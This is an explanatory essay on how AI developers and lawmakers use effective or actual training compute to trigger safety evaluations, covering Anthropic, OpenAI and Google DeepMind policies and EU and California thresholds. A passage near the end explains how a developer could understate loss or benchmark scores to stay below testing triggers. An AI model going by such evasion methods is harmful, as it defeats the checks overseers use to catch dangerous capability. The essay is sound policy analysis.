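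When a test sounded the alarm, Anthropic's response would depend on whether it was ready for the next level. If the required security was already in place, the company would activate it and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate how dangerous the model was, with three possible outcomes:

- **The test was too cautious.** If the buffer turned out to be larger than 6x and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before resuming.
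- **The model was close to the next level.** Training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place.
- **The model had already passed the next level.** Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them. The company would then revise the policy, for example by testing more often.

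If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a model already in use, and that the model could set off the alarm, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, because of the buffer, it usually would not need to withdraw the model altogether. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic suggested that higher safety levels might need more frequent tests, such as one after every twofold rise, or a more conservative buffer. With a 2x interval and a 6x buffer, the worst-case margin would be 3x instead of 1.5x. In the example of the 60-day run, the alarm would sound on day 30 and the model would reach the danger level on day 90, giving the testers 60 days instead of 30. The company would have to test twice as often.

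### What the buffer assumes

This method depends on setting the warning threshold correctly, which requires knowing how the test results of today's model relate to the abilities of a model with six times the effective compute. Anthropic had no example of a dangerous model, and it acknowledged that the levels above its current one described systems that nobody had built.

For the replication tests, Anthropic tried to create the buffer by choosing tasks simpler than real-world replication and setting the alarm to trigger when a model passed 50% of them. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic thought a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. These choices were cautious, but Anthropic gave no calculation connecting the 50% threshold to a factor of 6 in effective compute, so the size of the buffer was more a design goal than a measured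 quantity.

The scheme also assumes that dangerous abilities develop gradually. The test can work only if warning signs appear while the model is still a factor of 6 away from danger. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but a particular ability may not improve smoothly. Commenters on Larsen's post raised the possibility that a model could gain strong abilities within a single fourfold step that were absent in the smaller model. The earlier test would then find nothing, and the next one would come too late, even if the company measured effective compute perfectly. Anthropic's plan for locking down the weights covers this situation, but only after the model has gained the abilities.

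Tests in the middle of training may also underestimate how well the finished model will perform. The unfinished model has not yet gone through the later stages of fine-tuning, and Anthropic noted that performance might not rise linearly with compute during a run. The company committed to some fine-tuning before each of these tests and relied on the buffer to cover the remaining difference. That would use up part of the factor of 1.5 meant to allow time for testing.

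Post-training enhancements could also use up the buffer. Davidson and colleagues had found that most techniques gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 5 on some benchmark, close to the whole 6x. Even small changes in prompting can matter. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which offering a language model a $300,000 tip for a better answer improved its performance. It also points out that a test shows only an example of what a model can do, not the upper limit. Anthropic agreed that nobody could yet put an upper limit on a model's capabilities, and responded by committing to test models with close to the best techniques it knew, so that the result would already include most of the available gains. Techniques discovered later would not be covered until the next three-monthly test.

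### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. It would release a model only if every risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and develop it further only if every risk was high or lower. It planned to test before, during and after training, as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever there was "a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough".

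OpenAI did not define effective compute in the document. The measure normally counts better algorithms, but the separate mention of breakthroughs covers cases that a measurement could miss. A technique might improve reasoning without lowering the loss, or a new architecture might do well in small experiments before anyone knows its multiplier at full scale. OpenAI's staff could order new tests in such cases without calculating anything, although they would have to judge which breakthroughs were major. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi quotes a shorter summary in which OpenAI mentions only the 2x rule, and only for training runs.

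In the draft framework, OpenAI planned to forecast when its models would reach each risk level, so that it could prepare the safeguards in time, but it did not set a numerical safety buffer like Anthropic's. A dedicated team would report on the risks every month. In one of the framework's example scenarios, this team discovers a much more effective prompting method and calculates that a model in development will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing the model until it has sufficient safeguards.

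In the framework, OpenAI also counts the ability to improve compute efficiency as a sign of danger. One of its examples of critical autonomy is a model that can do AI research without human help, such as finding and confirming a way to halve the compute needed for training. OpenAI feared that such a model could set off runaway self-improvement. Here the compute multiplier measures the model's research ability rather than how its developer trained it.

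Google DeepMind joined the other two companies on 17 May 2024, when *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced its plans. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a heightened risk unless the company takes precautions. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It expected to have the framework in operation by early 2025. If a model triggered a warning in these tests before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

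Google DeepMind defines effective compute differently from Anthropic, as a measure of a model's performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. It does not specify a reference model, test or formula. It estimates that a sixfold rise in effective compute corresponds roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times larger. This agrees with the rule that training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token. Under that rule, if a developer increases the parameters and the training text by the same factor, a sixfold rise in compute multiplies each by the square root of 6, or about 2.4. The estimate would not apply if the rise came from a better architecture, since the model might not grow at all.

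Google DeepMind wanted its alarms to go off before a model was within a factor of 6 in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. The scheme resembles Anthropic's buffer but is less cautious because the testing interval is longer. If the alarm level is again 10²⁵ and the danger level is 6 × 10²⁵, a model tested just below 10²⁵ would not set off the alarm. The next test would come after a sixfold rise, just below 6 × 10²⁵. That test would still be in time, but the model would be almost at the danger level before testing started. To continue training during the tests, Google DeepMind would need an alarm level lower than its stated minimum.

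The three rules, as the companies first published them, were:

| Company | Rise in effective compute that triggers tests | Other triggers | Safety buffer | Meaning of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | Every three months | 6x (intended) | Compute needed without newer techniques; loss given as an example |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | Major algorithmic breakthrough; any other time a non-trivial change is likely | No figure | Not defined |
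| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x (an aim) | Every three months of fine-tuning progress (an aim) | At least 6x, or three months of fine-tuning | Performance measure based on scaling laws |

If effective compute rose a hundredfold, Anthropic would run three rounds of tests at these intervals, OpenAI six and Google DeepMind two, not counting those required for other reasons. This comparison assumes the companies measured effective compute in the same way. The same improvement can have a multiplier of 2 on one test and 10 on another, so a 2x rule based on one test is not necessarily stricter than a 6x rule based on another.

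Anthropic also made a firmer commitment than Google DeepMind. Anthropic wrote that it would test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, while Google DeepMind said only that it was aiming to follow its intervals. The essay *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* drew attention to this wording.

Some readers overlooked the word "effective". Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that the company would test again whenever the computing power used in training increased sixfold. Anderson-Samways and colleagues similarly described Anthropic's trigger as a fourfold jump in computing power. If a company switched to an architecture with a multiplier of 3 and doubled its training compute, its effective compute would rise sixfold, and a test would be due under Google DeepMind's actual rule. If only raw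 compute counted, the company would still be far from its next test.

### Early guidance on testing intervals

METR's September 2023 account of scaling policies, the first outside guidance on the same problem, left companies to decide how much a model could change between tests. It used "scaling" broadly, to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning, so a developer following its advice would have to watch for these changes as well as larger training runs.

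The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) went into more detail about timing. The government published it in October 2023, days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, as a list of possible practices and not as a set of requirements. It suggested testing at several stages:

- **Before training:** test earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous abilities and other relevant properties change with size.
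- **During training and fine-tuning:** test at checkpoints chosen in advance, and consider pausing or changing the run if the results differ from the predictions.
- **After training:** test extensively before release, with more work for riskier deployments.
- **After release:** test at regular intervals, especially after a major update or other development that makes the earlier results out of date.

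A company could set its checkpoints by effective compute, as Anthropic did, by actual FLOPs, or by date. The government also recommended buffers, meaning thresholds set deliberately low so that a company would act well before the most worrying level, but it did not suggest how large they should be. Its advice to test earlier models would help a company decide, because results from models of several sizes show how quickly an ability grows and whether it tends to appear suddenly. With such data, a company could check whether a 6x buffer was large enough, at least for abilities that smaller models already had to some degree.

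In March 2024, Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared Anthropic's policy with the UK guidance. They judged the policy's monitoring during training to be "decently strong", but found much less about monitoring after deployment. They did not discuss whether 4x was the right interval. Their main criticism was that the thresholds were too vague for outsiders to verify. Experts could disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold defined by terms such as a "substantial" increase in risk, and frequent testing would not settle that disagreement.

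The UK's AI Safety Institute, which tests other organisations' models, reported that it focused on those likely to match or surpass the best existing models. It said one way to identify them was to use scaling laws, with training compute as a proxy for capability. It acknowledged that this could miss other risky systems, and hoped to develop a better way to identify models that might show a sudden jump in capability.

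By August 2024, the companies with detailed policies commonly timed their tests both by effective compute and at regular intervals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which compares the three policies, explains why. Effective compute accounts for larger training runs and more efficient algorithms, while regular tests can catch improvements from fine-tuning and from better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. METR describes both kinds of test as requirements in all three policies, which slightly overstates what two of the companies had committed to. Google DeepMind had only stated the tests as an aim, and OpenAI had promised to test as often as necessary without setting an interval in months, although the team in its example scenario tests monthly.

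## 2024: a first disputed case and the argument against the measure

The first public dispute over an effective-compute trigger came in June 2024, nine months after Anthropic introduced its fourfold rule. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that the model had not reached the trigger, although it did far better than its predecessor on one of the company's own coding tests. Some readers concluded that the fourfold interval was too wide. Thomas Larsen argued more broadly that companies would usually do better to drop effective compute and base their triggers on benchmark scores.

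### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* compares the new model with Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's most capable. In the coding test, a model receives an open-source codebase and a written description of an improvement, such as a bug fix. It must edit the right files, usually three or four but sometimes as many as twenty, and can run its code and correct mistakes as it goes. A solution counts only if it passes all the codebase's tests, which the model cannot see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%. That increase is larger than the gap between Opus and Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, which solved 17%.

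The gains on public benchmarks were mostly smaller, and varied a lot:

| Test | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding test | 38% | 64% | 26 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60.1% | 71.1% | 11.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 59.4% | 9.0 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 84.9% | 92.0% | 7.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge, five examples in the prompt) | 86.8% | 88.7% | 1.9 |
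| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.0% | 96.4% | 1.4 |

Anthropic wrote that the model was an improvement but did not trigger the fourfold threshold, so it did not have to repeat the full set of tests it had run on Claude 3 Opus. It gave no figure for the rise in effective compute, so an outsider could not tell whether the rise was 1.5-fold or 3.9-fold. It also did not name the reference model or the test used to measure the rise.

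The company tested the model anyway. It explained that it still had a lot to learn about how to run such tests and how often, and that it had promised governments to do targeted testing before any major release. Its staff covered three areas:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** automated tests of the model's knowledge, and a measurement of how much it helped non-experts with related tasks.
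- **Cybersecurity:** "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model had to find and exploit weaknesses in software.
- **Autonomy:** programming tasks similar to those in the coding test.

For each area, Anthropic set a score in advance as a cautious sign that the model was approaching ASL-3. If the model had exceeded any of these scores, a council of staff and outside experts would have decided whether it needed more intensive tests or stronger protections. The testers also used internal techniques to get answers the model would normally withhold, though Anthropic acknowledged that the results might still understate its abilities. The UK's AI Safety Institute tested a nearly finished version before release and shared its results with its American counterpart, and METR did an initial exploration of the model's autonomy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than Claude 3 Opus in the risky areas but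 stayed below all the preset scores, and Anthropic kept it at ASL-2.

Nothing dangerous got through, but only because Anthropic chose to do more than its fourfold rule required. One reader, in an online discussion of the release, objected that new safety tests should be compulsory whenever a model comes close to doubling its score on such a test. The reader thought the coding test was unusually valid and relevant to whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help. They would have preferred a lower threshold. Failing that, they wanted Anthropic to commit to reconsidering both the threshold and its main forecasting method if a new model scored at least 10% higher on a test of dangerous capabilities than that method had predicted.

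The coding scores do not settle whether the fourfold interval was too wide. Coding ability may rise steeply with effective compute, in which case a shorter interval would help. Alternatively, much of the gain may have come from techniques that effective compute did not capture, in which case even a twofold threshold might not have been reached. Anthropic's account somewhat supports the second explanation, since it called the gains in risky areas consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had applied. The reader's proposed forecast would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. If the company had predicted a score of about 64% from the model's effective compute, that would have indicated that the measure was working and the interval was the problem, whereas a prediction of 45% would have counted against the measure.

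### Small models trained on extra data

Another commenter in the same discussion thought that the trouble lay in how developers divide compute between parameters and text. The Chinchilla study had found that the best result for a given budget comes from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Developers often go far beyond that ratio with a small model, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. The commenter suspected from the lower price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was a model of this kind, and imagined a company that trains three models in turn. N is the number of parameters in the first:

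| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Actual compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | N | 20N | 20 | 120N² |
| Small model | N/3 | 180N | 540 | 360N² |
| Large model | 3N | 60N | 20 | 1,080N² |

The last column follows from the rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token. For the small model, this gives 6 × N/3 × 180N = 360N² FLOPs.

Each model uses three times as much compute as the one before, so neither step reaches a fourfold trigger. But the small model performs about as well as the starting model, because its extra training text only offsets its smaller size. All of the improvement appears in the large model, which uses nine times the compute of the starting model.

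Someone replied that the example counts actual compute, whereas effective compute is meant to adjust for inefficiencies such as a poor split between parameters and text. If the starting model and the small model perform equally well, they have the same effective compute.

The formula from the Chinchilla study supports the reply. If both of its exponents are 0.35, an illustrative value, the error due to limited size equals the error due to limited text at the best split. Setting each error to 1 in the starting model gives a total of 2. In the small model, the error due to size rises by a factor of 3^0.35, to 1.47, and the error due to text falls by a factor of 9^0.35, to 0.46. The total is 1.93, almost the same as in the starting model. In the large model, both errors fall to 0.68, for a total of 1.36.

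To convert these totals to effective compute, take models with the best split as the reference. On that curve, a total of 1.93 needs about 1.2 times the compute of the starting model, and a total of 1.36 needs nine times as much. The three counts come out as follows:

| Step | Rise in actual compute | Rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model to small model | 3x | 1.2x |
| Small model to large model | 3x | 7.4x |

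A fourfold trigger based on effective compute would therefore go off during the training of the large model, as it should.

The commenter answered that people also use the term in another way. They measure an architecture's compute multiplier by comparing well-balanced models, then multiply the actual compute of every later model by it. The commenter's example was a modernised transformer that reached the same loss as the original design with about a fifth of the compute. If all three models used that architecture, their effective compute would be 600N², 1,800N² and 5,400N², still a threefold increase at each step. Effective compute calculated this way, like actual compute, doesn't reflect how a model splits its budget.

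Anthropic's published definition fits the reply better, since the company said it would track how capabilities scaled, for example through loss. But nobody in the discussion, including the person defending the measure, knew how Anthropic had done the calculation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The example also depends on where the company starts counting. If it counts from the last model it tested, and it skipped the small model, the large model is nine times above the starting model even in actual compute, so a test is due. The count fails to trigger a test only if the company tests the small model anyway and restarts the count from there. This could happen in practice, since Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet voluntarily. A company could test a small model, find almost nothing new, reset its count at 360N², and then train the large model without another compute-based test. In effective compute,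 the large model would be more than seven times above the small one, which is outside the sixfold safety buffer. The large model might still be tested under the rule requiring tests every three months.

### Larsen's argument

Larsen argues in his post that adjusting a count of FLOPs for better algorithms is tempting but too ambiguous to be useful, because the adjustment depends on a benchmark, a scale and a baseline that people seldom state. He credits the post mainly to conversations with the forecaster Eli Lifland.

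His point about the benchmark is that post-training enhancements can make a model better at actual tasks without changing its perplexity. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and people often calculate effective compute from it. He also cites Davidson and colleagues' estimates of how widely such gains vary between benchmarks.

Later evidence strongly supports this step. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, points out that the loss a model reaches in pretraining does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning is the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, lists some of his figures, including scores on a capability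 index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

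An effective-compute trigger based only on pretraining loss would have missed the whole rise from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.6 is a popular name for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, the American and British institutes tested that model jointly before release. The figures exclude Claude 3 Opus, so they cannot show how much of the June jump came from post-training.

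Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes from OpenAI's published losses that its pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The early part of the loss curve is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during this period. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect in open-weight models. Among reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, scores on a capability index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed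 models.

Some evidence points the other way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of publicly released models, found that the best performance reliably achievable with a given compute budget stayed stable over time for most tasks, with the notable exception of mathematical reasoning. It also confirmed that two teams with the same budget can end up with very different models after post-training. Compute may therefore still be a fair guide to the best performance achievable for many abilities, even where it doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will perform.

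### The flattening curve

Larsen bases his point about scale on the 2020 comparison of LSTMs and transformers, in which the LSTMs fell further behind as the models grew. He argues that if an LSTM's loss stops improving at some scale, switching to a transformer could count as a million-fold gain in effective compute even if the difference in capability is small.

The arithmetic is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that from 10²⁴ FLOPs upwards an LSTM has almost stopped improving, and follows the curve

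L = 2.66 + 0.04 × (C/10²⁴)^(−0.1)

At 10²⁴ FLOPs the LSTM's loss is 2.70. A transformer trained with the same compute reaches 2.67, only 1% lower. To match it, the LSTM would have to reduce the second term from 0.04 to 0.01, which takes 4¹⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The multiplier is this large because the LSTM's curve is so flat. On the reference curve used earlier, which also gives 2.70 at 10²⁴ FLOPs but is still falling steadily, the same improvement has a multiplier of only 1.4.

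It is less clear that the difference in capability would be small, because a few per cent of loss can matter a great deal. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models on its own test text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives them as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a fall of 8% between two models of very different ability. Larsen needs only the weaker claim that effective compute can grow enormously while capability does not, and the example supports that, since a gain in capability worth 1.4 times the compute on one curve is hardly worth a million times on another.

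The effect on a testing trigger depends on which model's loss falls faster. With the flattening LSTM as its reference, a company would have to run new tests each time the loss fell by about 0.005, a difference so small that it could easily be measurement error. Most of those tests would be unnecessary, which would waste effort but put no one at risk. A reference whose loss falls faster than the new model's is more dangerous, because the new model's improvements then look small and the tests come late. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed an LSTM as its reference, so the million-fold figure is best read as a warning about extrapolation. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments that tested whether real changes of architecture shift the multiplier this much.

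Larsen adds that the measure works poorly for systems that are better than a language model at reasoning but worse at recalling facts. Such a system might match the reference model at ten times its compute on one test and at half its compute on another, with no obvious way to combine the two results. GPT-4.5 and o3 are a similar case. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, and therefore more effective compute when measured by loss, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the capability index.

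### The unstated baseline

Larsen complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI specified these details in its policy. OpenAI had given no definition, and Anthropic had given a rough one that left open the baseline techniques, the scale at which to compare models, and how to treat enhancements that raise ability without lowering loss.

This matters less for a trigger than for an absolute figure, because a trigger depends on the ratio between the effective compute of two of the company's own models, and part of the baseline cancels out of that ratio. In the earlier invented example, a model with a loss of 2.573 had a multiplier of 4 over the reference and 25 over a still older design. But suppose the last model tested had a loss of 2.70. On the reference's curve, effective compute rises from about 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁴ between the two models. On the older design's curve, it rises from about 6.2 ×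 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵. Both rises are fourfold, so a test is due at the same moment whichever baseline the company picks.

The two baselines agree because their curves have the same floor and exponent. If the reference's exponent were 0.05 instead of 0.1, with the same floor, the same improvement would count as a 16-fold rise, and Anthropic would have to test its model. With an exponent of 0.2, it would count as a twofold rise, and Anthropic would not have to test. A company could also change its baseline between tests without telling anyone. A fourfold rule with an unstated reference still has meaning, but only the company can apply or check it.

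### A trigger based on benchmark scores

Larsen proposes dropping the conversion to compute. A company would instead pick a benchmark that is easy to run, such as MMLU or GPQA, and carry out its thorough safety tests after every 5% rise in the score. He thinks this would be clearer, less likely to give strange results, and more robust to changes in model design. Running the benchmark would cost little.

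Under a rule requiring a test after a five-point benchmark gain, Anthropic would have had to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet based on its 9-point gain on GPQA Diamond, but not based on its 1.9-point gain on MMLU. The main weakness of such a rule is that the outcome depends on the choice of benchmark, as it also does with effective compute. Its advantage over effective compute is that everyone can see which benchmark was chosen.

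A five-point gain also means different things at different scores. As the essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* notes, someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, and a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Scores are also capped at 100%, so a model at 88.7% on MMLU can rise by five points only twice more, and one at 96.4% on GSM8K cannot do so at all. A company would have to keep replacing its benchmarks with harder ones and decide each time how large a gain should count.

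Dropping effective compute would also remove the common unit that Anthropic used to compare its testing interval with its safety buffer. Making the same comparison with a five-point interval on GPQA would require knowing how many more points a model could gain before becoming dangerous. The loss is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had not measured its sixfold buffer either.

The objection that Larsen takes most seriously is that a benchmark is easier to game than a count of FLOPs. He answers that effective compute also depends on a benchmark. A company could make its model perform poorly on the chosen test and then claim that its effective compute had not risen, even if the model was plainly more capable overall.

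He is right about effective compute calculated from a model's own loss. Kaplan lists several drawbacks of basing limits on AI development on loss, including that a developer can shift the figure through the training set-up or the format of the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing that letter. An inspector would notice this at once. Subtler changes would be harder to judge, because a company might have honest reasons for dividing text into tokens differently or for training on something other than predicting the next token. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think outside auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps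 train the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden.

Loss may even be easier to manipulate than a benchmark score. On the invented reference curve, a company could disguise a sixfold rise in effective compute as a fourfold one by making the measured loss a little over 1% worse. To get a nine-point gain on GPQA below a five-point trigger, it would have to hide more than four points. Companies also advertise their benchmark scores and have a commercial reason to want them high, while they have rarely published their losses. A company is more likely to abuse a benchmark by training on questions that resemble it, which inflates the score. At first that only brings the safety tests forward, but once the score is near its ceiling, it can no longer rise enough to trigger them.

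Larsen's answer is weaker for the other way of calculating effective compute, multiplying actual FLOPs by a multiplier measured beforehand. A poor score when the model is tested would not lower that figure, so a company would have to understate the multiplier. An auditor with access to the training records could still check the number of operations, which is one of the arguments for counting actual FLOPs alone.

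## 2024 to 2026: why laws count actual FLOPs instead

The European Union and California both decide which AI models get extra scrutiny by counting the operations performed in training, with no adjustment for better methods. Effective compute would track capability more closely, but it depends on the choice of a reference model and a test. A company can make that choice itself for an internal rule, whereas a legal threshold applies to many developers, some of whom would rather stay below it. They all need to calculate the number the same way, and outsiders need to be able to check it.

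### Six criteria for a legal threshold

Heim and Koessler judged actual and effective compute on the same six criteria:

| Criterion | Actual training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Link to risk | Real but crude | As good as the test behind it |
| Ease of measurement | Simple and cheap | Hard, with no agreed method |
| Resistance to circumvention | Fairly high | Depends on the test; low for benchmarks |
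| Availability before training | Developers can estimate it from their plans | Only unreliable forecasts |
| Outside verification | Possible without company secrets | May require company secrets |
| Link to development cost | Proportional | Correlated |

Even actual compute is only loosely linked to risk, because it correlates imperfectly with loss, as loss does with capability and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute no better if a developer calculates it from loss. That seems a little harsh, since loss at least reflects a better architecture. They also worry that people might mistake a figure combining compute with performance for a complete measure of risk, and so put less effort into assessing the risk itself.

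To make effective compute measurable, a regulator would have to specify which test developers should run, when they should run it, and which prompting methods they may use. Suppose two companies had identical models. The first tests its model straight after pretraining, while the second waits until after fine-tuning and lets the model reason step by step. The second could report several times as much effective compute.

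Some precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, have to be in place before training ends. A large run can need tens of thousands of chips, so a company works out the number of operations well in advance. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that EU lawmakers relied on this planning when they expected developers to know early that a model would cross the threshold. To know the effective compute that early, developers would have to forecast the model's performance, and forecasts of benchmark scores are unreliable.

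The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. To check effective compute, an inspector would need the model's test results, the reference model's curve and perhaps details of the training method. Publishing effective compute could also reveal a trade secret, since anyone could divide it by the actual compute to see how much the developer's methods had improved. Heim and Koessler fear this would intensify competition.

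The link to cost matters because regulators want to avoid burdening small companies. Heim and Koessler roughly estimate that renting the chips costs $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶. A small company with unusually efficient methods could reach high effective compute on a much smaller budget, and if laws counted effective compute, it would have the same duties as far richer competitors.

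Heim and Koessler concluded that effective compute is best suited to internal use, such as deciding when during training a company runs its safety tests. The company has the access and expertise to measure it, which a regulator may lack. They recommended against using it in regulation for now, because researchers would first have to develop a standard method, including which test to run and when. They mention "a nominal basket of benchmarks" as one possibility, which could make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Every model would take the same set of tests, but someone would still have to decide how much each test counts and replace the tests that models had mastered. Even then, nobody would know a model's effective compute before training it.

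### The thresholds in force

US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set an early legal threshold. Companies had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

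The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, includes amendments up to 27 July 2026 and still has the 10²⁵ figure.

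The count creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest with evidence of the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A very efficient model could therefore still come under the rules, but only if the Commission noticed it and decided to include it.

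California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) confirms that the law took effect in 2026. The legal definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. It includes integer operations, whereas the EU threshold mentions only floating-point ones. Heim and Koessler prefer the broader wording in case developers switch to another kind of arithmetic. The National Law Review notes that the law's most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

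SB 53 requires the department to review the definition every year and consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler had used almost the same criteria, and effective compute does badly on all three. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026).

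### Keeping a fixed count up to date

A law's FLOP threshold stays the same while training methods improve. Suppose efficiency rises 2.8-fold a year, roughly the average rate implied by Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time. If a model took 10²⁵ FLOPs to train in 2024, a developer could match it with about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in 2025 and 1.3 × 10²⁴ in 2026. The 2026 model would be just as capable but well below the EU threshold. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips would cost about $900,000 instead of $7 million, so many more developers could afford to train such a model.

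The rate is uncertain, and later experiments suggest that no single rate applies to all models. If efficiency rose only 1.5-fold a year, the developer would still need about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in 2026.

A threshold in effective FLOPs would in principle solve this problem. With the methods of 2024 as the reference, the 2026 model would have a compute multiplier of about 7.8 and an effective compute of 10²⁵, right at the threshold. But whether the rules applied to it would depend on how accurately the developer measured the multiplier. A developer that measured 7 instead of 7.8 would report about 9 × 10²⁴ and avoid the rules. An error of about 0.4% in the loss would cause that difference on the invented reference curve from the earlier examples.

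Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect technological developments, including algorithmic improvements. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law, and it can also add benchmarks and other indicators. It could therefore use an estimate of average efficiency gains to change one number for everyone, which is simpler than asking each developer to calculate its own multiplier. Recital 111 of the Act (as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) describes the figure as an "initial threshold" that should change over time.

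It is less clear which way the threshold should move. To keep covering models of a given capability, the Commission would have to lower it, in this example to 1.3 × 10²⁴ after two years. But under Article 51(3), the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art", and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean a moving group at the frontier. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, so a threshold that followed it for two years would rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶. These two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100, so the aim of the rule matters much more here than the exact rate of efficiency gains.

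Article 51(3) also mentions "increased hardware efficiency", which Heim and Koessler think may reflect a misunderstanding. Cheaper computation does not change what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs can do, but it lets more developers afford to train one. That may be a reason to raise the threshold and spare smaller developers, though society would then accept more risk.

California's procedure is slower. According to a September 2025 State Assembly committee analysis, amendments to the bill removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers it covers. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to amend the law to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

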